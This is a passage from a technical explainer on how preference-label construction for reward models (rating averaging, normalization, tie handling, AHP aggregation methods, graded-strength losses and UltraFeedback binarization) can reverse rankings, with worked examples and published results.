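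None of these flips can occur if at least one rater puts A above C and none puts C above A, because every term in every construction is then positive or zero. A weaker condition is enough for a change of scale. If each response's ratings are sorted from lowest to highest and one list is at least as high as the other at every position, no increasing relabelling applied to all raters can reverse the averages. A's sorted ratings are 1, 5, 5 and C's are 4, 4, 4, so A is lower in the first position and higher in the other two, and the order of their averages depends on the labels. This condition does not prevent a flip when only the sign of each rater's preference is kept. If three raters give one response 2, 3 and 1 and another 1, 2 and 4, the second has the better sorted list and the higher mean, but two of the three raters prefer the first.

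Ratios are the hardest of the three to defend, because a scale from 1 to 5 has no meaningful zero. Using differences assumes that a point means the same for every rater and at every level, while using only signs assumes that a narrow preference should count as much as a strong one.

### When raters score different responses

The mean difference and the raw average can give different orders when some ratings are missing. Suppose a strict rater gives A a 3 and B a 2, and a lenient rater scores only B and gives it a 5. B has the higher raw average, 3.5 to 3, but the mean difference favors A by one point because it uses only the rater who scored both.

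Gleich and Lim tested this in a simulation with 1,000 users and 100 items. Each user had a personal centre and sensitivity, and users rated between 1.1 and 10 items on average. Rankings built from mean differences were closer to the true order than rankings by mean rating at every level of noise. The advantage was largest when users rated few items and the noise was moderate.

In the Netflix data, the 15 titles with the highest mean ratings include two seasons of *Trailer Park Boys* and the cartoon *Tenchi Muyo!*. Gleich and Lim attribute this to how few viewers had compared these titles with others. Their two pairwise lists include *The Godfather* and the *Star Wars* films instead. There is no true order to check these lists against, but the pairwise ones are more plausible rankings of what viewers in general prefer.

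The two pairwise lists share 12 of their 15 entries but disagree on order. The one built from log odds puts *The Shawshank Redemption* above *The Godfather*, and the one built from mean differences reverses them. The second list also leaves out pairs that fewer than 30 viewers had rated, which may also contribute to the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues, who ranked six films from the same source, dropped the log odds because they gave poor results.

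Missing ratings can also make mean differences inconsistent. If one rater gives A a 5 and B a 4, another gives B a 5 and C a 4, and a third gives C a 5 and A a 4, the mean differences form a cycle, although no two raters disagree about the order of any pair. A difference matrix is guaranteed to be consistent only if it is computed from a single complete list of scores or from averages over raters who all scored the same responses.

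### Dividing by each rater's spread

Raters differ in how much of the scale they use, and a common remedy is to standardize each rater's scores before averaging. Suppose rater 1, whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, gives A a 5 and B a 2. Rater 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, gives A a 3 and B a 4. The raw means are 4 for A and 3 for B. After standardization, the gap between the responses is

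$$\frac12\left(\frac{5-2}{2}+\frac{3-4}{0.5}\right)=\frac12(1.5-2)=-0.25,$$

so B is ahead. Each rater's own mean cancels because both raters scored both responses. The reversal comes entirely from dividing by the spread, which gives a point from rater 2 four times the weight of a point from rater 1.

(If the developer computes the spread from A and B alone, each rater's two scores become +1 and −1 whatever the original gap was, and standardizing amounts to taking a vote. With more responses in the set, the spread also depends on which ones they are, as with the other kinds of set-dependent normalization.)

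The correct order depends on why the spreads differ. Rater 1's scores may vary more only because that rater scored a more varied batch of responses. If so, both raters use the scale in the same way, and the raw means give the correct order.

The usual argument for standardizing is that some raters compress the scale. Gleich and Lim's simulation is built on a model of this kind, in which rater $\alpha$ reports

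$$R_{\alpha j}=a_\alpha+b_\alpha t_j+\varepsilon_{\alpha j},$$

rounded to a whole number, where $t_j$ is the true quality, $a_\alpha$ the rater's centre, $b_\alpha$ the rater's sensitivity and $\varepsilon_{\alpha j}$ noise. It seems natural to divide by $b_\alpha$, but whether that helps depends on where the noise comes from. If the noise has the same size in rating points for everyone, the least-squares estimate of the true gap between A and B (ignoring the rounding) is

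$$\frac{\sum_\alpha b_\alpha\,(R_{\alpha A}-R_{\alpha B})}{\sum_\alpha b_\alpha^2}.$$

This gives more weight to the rater with the wider spread, whose scores contain more signal for the same noise. With sensitivities of 2 and 0.5, the estimate is 5.5/4.25, or about 1.3, in favor of A. If the noise instead arises in the rater's perception, before the rater chooses a score, the noise in the score scales with the rater's sensitivity. The standardized gaps are then equally reliable, and their average favors B.

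So standardizing is not justified just because raters compress the scale. A developer could test whether it is justified by asking raters to score some responses twice. If raters with narrower spreads also show proportionally smaller differences between their first and second scores, dividing by the spread is justified. Gleich and Lim added noise in rating points, which suits unstandardized differences, and they did not test standardized scores. Their simulation also gives about one user in six a negative sensitivity, which means those users tend to give better items lower scores. Dividing by the spread cannot correct for this.

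### Ties

Treating a small gap as a tie can reverse the majority when there are several raters, although for a single rater it can only delete a label. In the table of nine ratings, A beats C by two raters to one, but the two who prefer A rate it only one point higher, while the third rates C three points higher. If the script ignores gaps of one point, only the vote for C is left. Collapsing the scale into "good" (4 and 5) and "poor" has the same result.

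Exact ties cannot reverse a majority, since a rater who is indifferent between two responses supports neither, but they can still affect a ranking of three responses. Suppose four raters score A, B and C as 5, 4 and 3, and three others score them as 4, 5 and 4.

| | Raters for the first | Raters for the second | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| A against C | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| B against C | 7 | 0 | 0 |

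If a tie counts as half a win for each side, A has 9.5 wins and B has 10, and a Bradley-Terry model puts B ahead by 0.12. If the script drops the ties, C loses every remaining comparison. Without a penalty on large scores, C's score then falls without limit, the comparisons with C stop affecting the gap between A and B, and A leads B by $\log(4/3)$, or 0.29. Averaging each row of Gleich and Lim's two sign constructions produces the same reversal. When ties count as zero, A's row sums to 5/7 and B's to 6/7, and removing the ties raises A's sum to 8/7 while B's stays the same.

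The difference comes from how the conversions treat the judgments of three raters that A is no better than C. Dropping these judgments makes A look as dominant over C as B is. Counting each as half a win records what the raters said more accurately, although in this case it also ranks B above A, against a majority of four to three. A developer who wants to follow that majority has a reason to change how the scores are fitted, but not to delete the judgments about C.

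### When two methods read one matrix differently

Once a matrix exists, someone still has to derive scores from it. By Tran's theorem, any two of AHP's eigenvector, the row geometric mean and the tropical eigenvector can disagree completely about four or more items. (The tropical eigenvector replaces the sum in the eigenvector equation with a maximum.)

A small example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose A ties with B, C and D, while B is 1.5 times as good as C, C is 1.5 times as good as D, and D is 1.5 times as good as B. The entries in each row of the comparison matrix multiply to 1, so the geometric mean gives all four the same weight. The eigenvector method adds the entries instead. A lead of 1.5 and a deficit of 1/1.5 add up to about 2.17, while two ties add up to 2, so this method gives B, C and D about 4 per cent more weight than A.

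If A is now made 1 per cent better than each of the others, the geometric mean ranks A first. The eigenvector multiplies A's weight by 1.01, which is not enough to make up its 4 per cent deficit, so A stays last. The inconsistency ratio is about 0.05, within Saaty's limit of 0.1.

Tran's construction does the same in general. It starts from a matrix in which the geometric mean ties all the items while the tropical eigenvector ranks them strictly. It then adds a consistent matrix with any desired order, scaled down enough that it only breaks the ties. Finally, to extend the result to AHP's eigenvector, it raises every entry of the finished matrix to a high power. This doesn't change the geometric mean's order, but it makes the eigenvector's order match that of the tropical eigenvector.

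The methods can disagree only when the matrix is inconsistent, because the disagreement comes entirely from loops such as the one through B, C and D. A consistent matrix has no loops, so every method recovers the one list of scores behind it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a matrix computed from one complete list of scores or from averages of complete lists. The methods also agree when there are only three items, because the only possible loop runs through all three and raises none above the others.

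Tran (2012), in *HodgeRank is the limit of Perron Rank*, showed that AHP's eigenvector method, the geometric mean and the tropical eigenvector belong to one family. Tran raises each entry of the comparison matrix to the power $k$, takes the principal eigenvector, and then raises each of its entries to the power $1/k$. Setting $k=1$ gives AHP's method. The result approaches the tropical eigenvector as $k$ grows and the geometric mean as $k$ shrinks to zero. AHP's method and the geometric mean therefore converge as the stated preferences get milder.

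It is hard to guarantee that the eigenvector and the geometric mean will give the same order in a particular case. *Some Notes on the Similarity of Priority Vectors* (Mazurek, Kułakowski and colleagues, 2022) proves that they do if the smallest gap between neighbouring weights exceeds a bound based on the worst inconsistency in any three judgments. In the paper's simulation, only 3.9 per cent of 362,750 matrices with three options met this condition, and 0.2 per cent of those with four. The two methods always agree on three options, so the condition missed 96 per cent of cases in which agreement was certain, and failing it is little evidence that the orders differ.

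When there are several judges, combining their matrices can give a different order from combining their weights. Csató (2022), in *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method*, gives an example with two judges who hold exactly opposite views of four options. Combining their matrices with a geometric mean cancels their preferences and leaves all four options tied. But both judges' eigenvector weights are higher for the second option than for the first (35.0 against 32.4, and 9.05 against 8.86), so any reasonable average of the weights ranks the second option higher. With row geometric means, the two options tie either way, because multiplying across judges and multiplying along rows can be done in either order. Mean differences between ratings also give the same result either way, but signs can give different results, as with A and C in the table of nine ratings.

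Csató also simulated three million matrices for each size from four to nine options. The geometric mean weights lay almost exactly halfway between the eigenvector weights and the weights obtained by reversing each question, so the geometric mean is a sensible default for anyone who has to choose among these methods.

Reward models use none of the three. The closest result for preference labels is a theorem by Saari and Merlin (2000), which Jiang and colleagues quote. It compares the Borda count with Kemeny's rule, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest labels. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same order as the Borda count when all pairs are equally common. Each rule's first choice always ranks above its last choice under the other rule, but the two orders can otherwise differ in any way. With the five raters and the near copy, Kemeny's rule gives A, B, C and the Bradley-Terry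 model gives B, A, C.

### Matrices that allow a ranking without contradictions

Furtado and Johnson (2026), in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, study when a list of weights can agree with every judgment in a matrix. They use "rank reversal" more narrowly, to mean that the matrix rates $i$ above $j$ but $j$ has the higher weight. This can happen without adding, removing or rescaling anything. The Bradley-Terry ranking of the five raters has one such reversal, because it places B above A although most raters prefer A.

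A matrix without ties has contradiction-free weights exactly when it has no cycles. Furtado and Johnson call such a matrix order transitive. This can be checked by counting how many others each of the $n$ options beats. The matrix is order transitive if the counts include every number from 1 to $n-1$. They add that such a matrix always has contradiction-free weights that are also efficient, meaning that no other list of weights fits some entries better without fitting others worse.

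If the pairwise preferences contain cycles, any ranking must contradict some of them. With three or four options, it never has to contradict more than one pair, but the minimum can be three pairs with five options and seven pairs with seven options.

A method may not find such weights even when they exist. Furtado and Johnson give an order-transitive matrix of four options for which the weights 8, 4, 2, 1 and 8, 2, 4, 1 are both efficient. The second set ranks the third option above the second, although the matrix makes the second option twice as good as the third. All efficient weights give the same order only in a smaller class of matrices, which they call uniformly ordered. The majorities among the five raters are also order transitive (A over B, A over C and B over C), but the standard fit still contradicts one of them.

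A low inconsistency ratio also does not show that the labels can support a contradiction-free ranking. Raising every entry of a matrix to a small enough positive power brings it as close to consistency as one likes without changing which item wins each comparison, so all the unavoidable contradictions remain. A developer can check for them by looking for cycles among the majority preferences.

Furtado and Johnson used 50,000 random matrices to measure how often common methods contradict a judgment. Random weights reversed half of the pairs. With three options, the eigenvector and the geometric mean both reversed 22 per cent. With ten options, the eigenvector reversed 42 per cent and the geometric mean 37 per cent. With 25 options, they reversed 47 and 42 per cent.

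The result for three options can be derived exactly, and it shows how much of the problem is avoidable. Each judgment in the simulation is the ratio of two random numbers between 0 and 1. A quarter of such matrices are cycles, for which the geometric mean contradicts 5/3 of the three judgments on average. The other three quarters are order transitive, but in a third of them the geometric mean still contradicts one judgment. This happens, for example, if A is 1.1 times as good as B and twice as good as C, while B is nine times as good as C: the large lead over C lifts B above A. Altogether that makes

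$$\frac13\left(\frac14\cdot\frac53+\frac34\cdot\frac13\right)=\frac29,$$

or 22 per cent of pairs. A method that contradicted as few judgments as possible would reverse only a twelfth, or 8 per cent.

These frequencies do not carry over to preference data, because the simulated options have no underlying quality for the judgments to reflect, whereas raters usually agree to some extent about which responses are good. The comparison between methods is more informative than the frequencies themselves, and it favors the geometric mean. Part of the gap to the best possible result is deliberate, since a method that uses the sizes of preferences will sometimes overrule a narrow preference because of a large one elsewhere.

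### Which steps can flip a label

Every row of the table except the first applies to responses scored by several raters. "Disagree" means that at least one rater prefers the first response and at least one prefers the second.

| Step | Can it reverse two responses? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Turning one rater's scores into labels | No | The script treats both scores in the same way |
| Averaging ratios instead of differences | Yes | Neither response has the better sorted list of ratings |
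| Adding a constant to all scores | Only with ratios | Neither response has the better sorted list of ratings |
| Relabelling the scale with uneven steps | Yes with differences or ratios, no with signs | Neither response has the better sorted list of ratings |
| Taking signs before averaging | Yes | Raters disagree, and the minority has larger gaps |
| Subtracting each rater's mean | Only if different raters scored the two responses | Raters differ in leniency or scored different sets |
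| Dividing by each rater's spread | Yes | The same raters scored both, disagree, and have different spreads |
| Ignoring small gaps | Yes with signs | Raters disagree, and most gaps on the majority's side are small |
| Dropping exact ties | Not in a single pair, but it can in fitted scores | At least three responses, with more ties in some pairs than in others |
| Replacing the eigenvector with the geometric mean | Yes | An inconsistent matrix of at least four responses |

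## How strength of preference is turned into numbers

Some annotators say how much better one response is than another, in words such as "slightly" or "significantly". The developer then has to assign a number to each word, and the choice of numbers can change a ranking even if every judgment stays the same.

### Counting "more important" as 2 or as 6

Mazurek and Calvo take their example from a NASA manual on habitats for Gateway, a planned space station near the Moon. Astronauts compared 20 capabilities in pairs and marked one of each pair as more important or the two as equal. NASA coded "more important" as 2, "less important" as ½ and a tie as 1, and then applied AHP. If $k$ stands for the code for "more important", the matrix for the first six capabilities is

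$$M(k)=\begin{pmatrix}1&k&k&1&k&1\\ \tfrac1k&1&k&k&1&k\\ \tfrac1k&\tfrac1k&1&k&1&k\\ 1&\tfrac1k&\tfrac1k&1&k&k\\ \tfrac1k&1&1&\tfrac1k&1&k\\ 1&\tfrac1k&\tfrac1k&\tfrac1k&\tfrac1k&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table gives the eigenvector weights for two codings, along with the product of each row, which determines the order under the geometric mean.

| Capability | Weight at $k=2$ | Weight at $k=6$ | Row product |
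|---|---|---|---|
| Additional waste collection system | 0.231 | 0.340 | $k^3$ |
| Additional galley | 0.202 | 0.241 | $k^2$ |
| Room table | 0.162 | 0.147 | 1 |
| Trash removal | 0.163 | 0.137 | 1 |
| Trash storage | 0.139 | 0.086 | $k^{-1}$ |
| Interface | 0.103 | 0.050 | $k^{-4}$ |

The room table and trash removal swap places between $k=3$ and $k=4$. Each has two wins, two losses and a tie, but against different opponents. Trash removal ties with the waste collection system, which has the largest weight, and at $k=2$ that tie is enough to put it ahead. As $k$ grows, wins count for more, and the room table's win over trash removal is worth more than trash removal's win over trash storage, which has a smaller weight.

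A ranking by geometric mean cannot reverse in this way. Changing the code from 2 to 6 raises every entry to the power $\log 6/\log 2$, about 2.58, and leaves the ties at 1. This raises each row product to the same positive power, which keeps the products in the same order. The proof does not apply to the eigenvector method, because that method adds entries instead of multiplying them.

The geometric mean gives the two capabilities equal weight at every $k$, so the example only shows the coding deciding a near-tie. The inconsistency ratio is 0.08 at $k=2$, about 0.21 at $k=3$ and about 0.6 at $k=6$, and every coding that puts the room table ahead exceeds Saaty's limit of 0.1. But the astronauts' answers are the same under every coding, so the ratio partly measures the coding. The example also covers only six of the 20 capabilities and doesn't show whether NASA's own ranking would change.

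This type of reversal, which Mazurek and Calvo present as new, follows from Tran's result that the eigenvector method approaches the geometric mean as the coding gets milder. If the two methods rank a pair of options in opposite orders, the eigenvector method must therefore swap them at some milder coding.

### Uneven steps

With several grades of preference, a developer can also change the spacing between them, and then the geometric mean can reverse too. Suppose raters judge A slightly better than B, A moderately better than C, and B significantly better than C. The geometric mean ranks options by the row sums of the logarithms. If the three words have log strengths of 1, 2 and 3, A's row adds up to $1+2=3$ and B's to $-1+3=2$, so A comes first. If "significantly" counts as 9 instead, B's row adds up to 8 and B comes first. In general, B leads when

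$$\text{significantly} > \text{moderately} + 2\times\text{slightly}.$$

These judgments contain no cycle, but their strengths are inconsistent. If A is better than B, and B is significantly better than C, then A should be at least significantly better than C. Such inconsistencies can arise when different raters judge the pairs, or when one rater judges each pair separately.

Rank reversals cannot arise when a script computes preference strengths from one rater's scores, provided it compares every pair and never assigns a smaller number to a larger score difference. If A is rated above B, then A's score minus C's is greater than B's score minus C's for any response C. A's row in the comparison matrix is therefore at least as large as B's in every column, so neither the geometric mean nor the eigenvector can rank A below B.

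### Strength in the loss

Reward-model developers have put strength into the loss in several ways. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Three common losses are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{margin:}&\quad -\log\sigma(\Delta-m)\\ \text{scaled:}&\quad -m\log\sigma(\Delta)\\ \text{soft label:}&\quad -p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).\end{aligned}$$

The margin loss trains the reward model to leave a larger gap between two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. Meta used it for Llama 2 in 2023, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta also collected four grades for Llama 3, but treated the top two alike and discarded comparisons with the lower two.

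*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scaled loss, which weights each pair by 1, 2 or 3. This has the same effect as repeating the pair once, twice or three times in the data. A soft label replaces the certain statement "A is better" with a probability $p$ that A is better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values of $p$ for four grades.

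These formulas don't determine which numbers to use. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that *INF-ORM*, a 2024 reward model, used 1, 3 and 10 where Wang and colleagues used 1, 2 and 3.

Wang and colleagues compared the losses by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the same pairs with each loss. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the standard-loss and margin-loss models both scored 91.5, and the scaled-loss model scored 92.7. The standard-loss model scored lower than the margin-loss model on safety (90.5 against 94.6) but higher on reasoning (97.9 against 94.8), so the two models order some pairs differently. Their learning rates also differed, so the margins may not be the only cause.

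### When the labels conflict

Suppose three raters find A slightly better than B, and two find B significantly better than A. The table shows how far A's reward exceeds B's under each loss when these five labels are the only data.

| Loss | "Slightly" | "Significantly" | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | | | 0.41 |
| Margin | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Soft label | 0.75 | 0.95 | −0.12 |
| Scaled | 1 | 3 | −0.69 |
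| Scaled | 1 | 10 | −1.90 |

The scaled loss compares the total weight on each side, here 3 for the three weak preferences against 6 or 20 for the two strong ones. Soft labels work in much the same way, with each label weighted by how far it exceeds one half. The developer's choice of numbers therefore determines whether two strong preferences outweigh three weak ones.

Strong labels are less able to reverse the ranking under the margin loss. When the two scores are equal, each label contributes a gradient of magnitude $\sigma(m)$, which lies between ½ and 1, so strong labels cannot overturn a majority of two to one or more, but they can overturn a smaller one. If the three raters find A only negligibly better, Llama 2's margins are 0 and 3, and B scores 0.48 higher than A. Dividing all the margins by three puts A ahead by 0.03. Changing every margin by the same factor can therefore reverse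 the ranking. Changing every weight in the scaled loss by the same factor cannot do so without a penalty on large scores, because only the ratios of the weights matter.

### When one order fits every label

The three judgments about A, B and C, however, all agree with the order A, B, C. Under the margin and scaled losses, the total loss can therefore approach zero, but only if the model puts every pair in the right order. If training continues long enough and nothing restrains the scores, a model that can give each response any score will end up with that order, whatever positive numbers the developer chose.

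The earlier penalty on large scores can change this. Under the scaled loss with loss weights of 1, 3 and 10 for "slightly", "moderately" and "significantly", B scores 0.56 and A scores 0.51 at a penalty weight of 2. A moves ahead only when the penalty weight falls below about 1.55. With loss weights of 1, 2 and 3, A leads at every penalty weight. The condition under which B can lead is the one given above for the geometric mean, with loss weights in place of log strengths.

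Stopping early has a similar effect. In the first small step from equal scores, weights of 1, 3 and 10 raise A's score by 2 step sizes and B's by 4.5. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 raise A's score by 1.5 step sizes and B's by 1.

The margin loss cannot put B first in this example. If B's score were at least as high as A's, the label for A over B would pull A up and B down with a force of at least ½ each. No label can pull with a force of 1 or more, so B's total would be below ½ and A's above it. Under the penalty, the response with the larger total has the higher score, so A would score higher than B, which contradicts the assumption.

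Soft labels can reverse the order even without a penalty or early stopping. A soft label of 0.75 counts as a quarter of a vote for the other response, so the best-fitting reward gap is finite and the fit is a compromise between the three labels. If every pair is equally common, the fitted order follows the average win rate. Suppose the probabilities for A over B, A over C and B over C are 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. A's win probabilities then total 1.60 and B's total 1.20, so A ranks above B. If the probabilities are instead 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95, A's total is 1.30 and B's is 1.35, so B ranks above A even though A is still preferred in the direct comparison.

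When strengths are computed from one rater's scores, comparing every pair equally often prevents rank reversal under all three losses, at any penalty weight. As long as a larger rating gap never gets a smaller number, each comparison then pulls the higher-rated response up at least as strongly as the lower-rated one. Reversal can occur when some pairs are missing. In the earlier example, with ratings of 5 for A, 4 for B and 2 for five other responses, the script compared A only with B, and the standard loss ranked B first at penalty weights above about 0.5. Scaling each label by the rating gap lowers that threshold to about 0.32, so B ranks first over a wider range of weights.

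### Giving the words a meaning

To make the numbers less arbitrary, Liu and colleagues propose a guideline for annotators in which "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of the population would prefer the response. The number in the loss could then be checked against people's preferences. The main assumption is that the labels are right on average, meaning that the expected value of $Z$, the number recorded for a pair, equals the share of people who prefer the first response.

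Under this assumption, graded and plain labels provably have the same expected loss. With unlimited data, coding preference strength as numbers therefore causes no rank reversals beyond those that average win rates already cause. Finer grades help when data is limited because they have less random variation than plain wins or losses.

Their experiments used simulated labels. A large reward model supplied the "true" share for each pair, and the researchers rounded it at random to one of the permitted values, with probabilities chosen so that the average equalled the original share. With permitted values of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, a share of 0.62 became 0.5 in 60 per cent of cases and 0.8 in the other 40. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7 per cent with plain labels to 81.0 with five grades for a small Llama model, and from 82.4 to 85.8 for a small Gemma model. The gains were under half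 a percentage point on held-out pairs from the training source.

The simulation gives each grade its correct number, so these results show the value of correctly numbered grades. They do not show that people use "slightly better" for 75 per cent, and the experiments coded it as 0.8. If the real shares in the three-response example were 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95, coding them as 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 would rank A first, although B has the highest true average win rate.

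### Learning the steps from the data

Afsharrad and colleagues avoid choosing numbers by having the model learn where one grade ends and the next begins. They borrow this from ordinal regression, the standard statistical method for ordered categories. With three grades in each direction, thresholds $\zeta_1<\zeta_2<\zeta_3$ divide the positive score gaps, and "slightly better" covers the range from $\zeta_1$ to $\zeta_2$. If $s$ is the first response's score minus the second's, the probability of grade $z$ in favor of the first is

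$$P(z)=\sigma(\zeta_{z+1}-s)-\sigma(\zeta_z-s),$$

where the threshold above the top grade is infinite. Training minimizes $-\log P(z)$ over the scores and thresholds together. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for "worse" mirror those for "better". The asymmetric version learns them separately.

If some set of scores and thresholds puts every gap in its correct range, multiplying them all by a constant above 1 always lowers the loss, so there is no finite best solution. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore penalize large thresholds, which also limits the scores. In a training run without the penalty, the thresholds kept growing.

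Learned thresholds still give each grade a weight, but the weights come from the whole dataset instead of the developer's intuition. At equal scores, a label of grade $z$ has a weight of $\sigma(\zeta_z)+\sigma(\zeta_{z+1})-1$. Thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 would give "slightly" a weight of 0.44 and "significantly" a weight of 0.95, so the two strong votes would outweigh the three weak ones.

Learned thresholds also do not resolve the conflict between the labels for A, B and C. No symmetric thresholds fit all three labels, because a gap between A and C that includes a "significant" gap between B and C cannot be only "moderate". With only these labels and no penalty, the loss approaches its lower limit of $3\log 2$ as the scores of A and B become equal.

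The asymmetric version can even reverse a labelled preference. Scores of 2 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C fit all three labels if the thresholds are −2, 1 and 2.5, because the range for "slightly better" then includes negative gaps. These scores rank B above A, although A was labelled slightly better than B. Entering each pair in both orders rules out this solution.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two datasets with graded preferences and tested them on RewardBench and a harder benchmark, RM-Bench. The scores below are averages over the six combinations of model and dataset.

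| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Learned thresholds, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 |

The symmetric version had the highest score in seven of the twelve comparisons. The differences were small and inconsistent. For example, soft labels came first on RewardBench with one model trained on HelpSteer2 and last with the other two. All the runs used the same random seed, so chance may explain some of the variation.

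The paper also reports that the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 433 with the standard loss to 282 with symmetric thresholds, and that the average size of these errors fell by 87 per cent. The fall in average size is hard to interpret because the penalty on thresholds shrinks all the scores. Dividing every score by ten would shrink the errors by 90 per cent without changing the order of any pair.

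The noise tests are more informative about coding. The researchers moved a share of the training labels one grade up or down at random. Even when they shifted every label, the RewardBench score was 84.6, against 84.3 with clean labels. The shifts go up and down equally often, so there is little systematic bias for the thresholds to absorb, though Afsharrad and colleagues credit the thresholds with absorbing it. The shifts never turn a preference into its opposite, since "slightly better" becomes either a tie or "better". Replacing half the labels with random grades reversed many preferences and lowered the score to 75.7. For this kind of accuracy, the direction of the labels matters far more than the exact grade.

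*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* puts the grades in the model's output instead of the labels. For each response, the model gives a probability to every rating from 1 to 9. Training raises the probability that the chosen response has a higher rating than the rejected one, so only the order of the two ratings matters. In one version, quality labels also push the ratings of bad, normal and good responses towards 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. Switching to a scale from 0 to 9 with uneven ranges changed the average score on four benchmarks only from 73.9 to 73.8, but individual responses could still have changed order.

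The choice of numbers matters again when the model outputs a single reward, because that reward is the average rating. Suppose the model gives A a 60 per cent chance of a 7 and a 40 per cent chance of a 1, and gives B a 100 per cent chance of a 5. By the measure used in training, A beats B 60 per cent of the time. But A's average is 4.6, so B gets the higher reward. If the top ratings were spaced more widely, so that a 7 counted as 9 while a 5 still counted as 5, A's average would be 5.8 and A would get the higher reward.

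## What published preference datasets do with ratings

The usual script for converting ratings into preferences averages each response's aspect ratings and compares the averages. UltraFeedback, its main binarized versions and NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets contain no step that divides ratings by a sum, maximum, range or spread computed from the responses to the same prompt, so the Belton-Gear reversal cannot occur in them.

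The choice of score, the handling of missing ratings and ties, and above all the selection of pairs can still flip labels. The evidence also covers only open datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) notes that most leading developers do not disclose their preference pairs.

### UltraFeedback's two sets of scores

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, four language models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. GPT-4, rather than people, then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of what each score means.

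GPT-4 saw all four responses to a prompt together when it gave these aspect ratings. In a separate step, it saw each response alone, critiqued it and gave it an overall score of up to 10. In Saaty's terms, the overall score is absolute measurement, while the aspect ratings are closer to relative measurement.

Cui and colleagues recommend having GPT-4 rate several responses at once so that it can apply the same standard to all of them. But each rating may then depend on the other three responses. If a different model had written the fourth response, GPT-4 might have rated the first two differently, and the preference label for that pair could have flipped. This would not be a rank reversal, because the judgments themselves would have changed, but a reward model that scores one response at a time cannot account for it. A developer could measure the effect by having GPT-4 rate the same two responses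 again alongside different ones.

Cui and colleagues trained their reward model, UltraRM, on pairs of responses, preferring the one with the higher average across the four aspect ratings. Each prompt has four responses, which make six pairs, so the dataset could have produced 383,802 pairs, but the training set has 340,025. Ties probably account for most of the missing 11 per cent, since a tied pair has no winner.

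When ratings are averaged over aspects, the spacing of the scale can change which response ranks higher, just as it can when they are averaged over raters. A response rated 4, 4, 4 and 4 averages 4 and beats one rated 5, 5, 3 and 2, which averages 3.75. If the developer relabels the scale from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, the second response wins with an average of 9.25 against 9.

Missing ratings can also cause rank reversals. *MAPES* (2026), which trains separate expert models for different values, removes UltraFeedback pairs with incomplete ratings. A script that averaged only the available ratings could reverse a clear preference. Suppose response A has ratings of 5, 4 and 4 on three aspects but none for truthfulness, and response B has 5, 5 and 5 on the same three aspects and a 2 for truthfulness. A's average is 4.33 and B's is 4.25, so A is preferred, although B is at least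 as good on every aspect that GPT-4 rated for both.

### Which score picks the winner

Many developers use a smaller, "binarized" version of UltraFeedback with one pair per prompt. The best-known version comes from *Zephyr*, by Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face (2023). They used it for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same kind of loss as reward model training, so the same label errors can affect it.

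Accounts of the binarized version differ on which score was used to choose responses. Tunstall and colleagues write that they chose the response with the highest mean score. Argilla, a data annotation company that trained a rival model called Notus, reports that Tunstall and colleagues used the overall score from the critiques. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) also says the response with the highest overall score was chosen.

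Argilla's account is more likely to be right. When the company built its own version from the mean of the aspect ratings, the chosen response changed for about half of the prompts. This would be very unlikely if Zephyr's version had used the same mean.

Two unrelated ways of picking one response out of four would disagree 75 per cent of the time, so a disagreement of 50 per cent is large. Some of it may come from ties, because a mean of four ratings from 1 to 5 can take only 17 values. Two responses will often share first place, and the script has to pick one arbitrarily. But when each score has a single top response and the two differ, the scores must rank those two responses in opposite orders.

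GPT-4 gave the overall scores and the aspect ratings as separate judgments, so this disagreement is not strictly a rank reversal. However, the choice between the two sets of ratings affects the resulting dataset more than any rescaling of either one.

Training results slightly favor the aspect mean. UltraRM predicted human preferences with an average accuracy of 71.0 per cent across four test sets when trained on aspect means, and 69.9 per cent when trained on overall scores. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 60,908 pairs from each type of score and trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on aspect-mean pairs averaged 61.0 across benchmarks, and the other averaged 60.3.

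### The wrong tens

The overall scores also contained an error. According to the *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, Argilla sorted the chosen responses by score and noticed bad ones at the top. Most of these responses had an overall score of 10, the highest possible, even though GPT-4's critiques of them were highly negative. Argilla first found hundreds of such cases and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. It reported the bug and switched to the aspect ratings while the original dataset was being repaired. The UltraFeedback team released corrected overall scores at the end of 2023.

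An error of this kind is especially harmful when the script chooses the response with the highest score, because a bad response with a false 10 will nearly always become the preferred answer for its prompt. If the script had chosen pairs at random, the same response would have appeared in only half of them.

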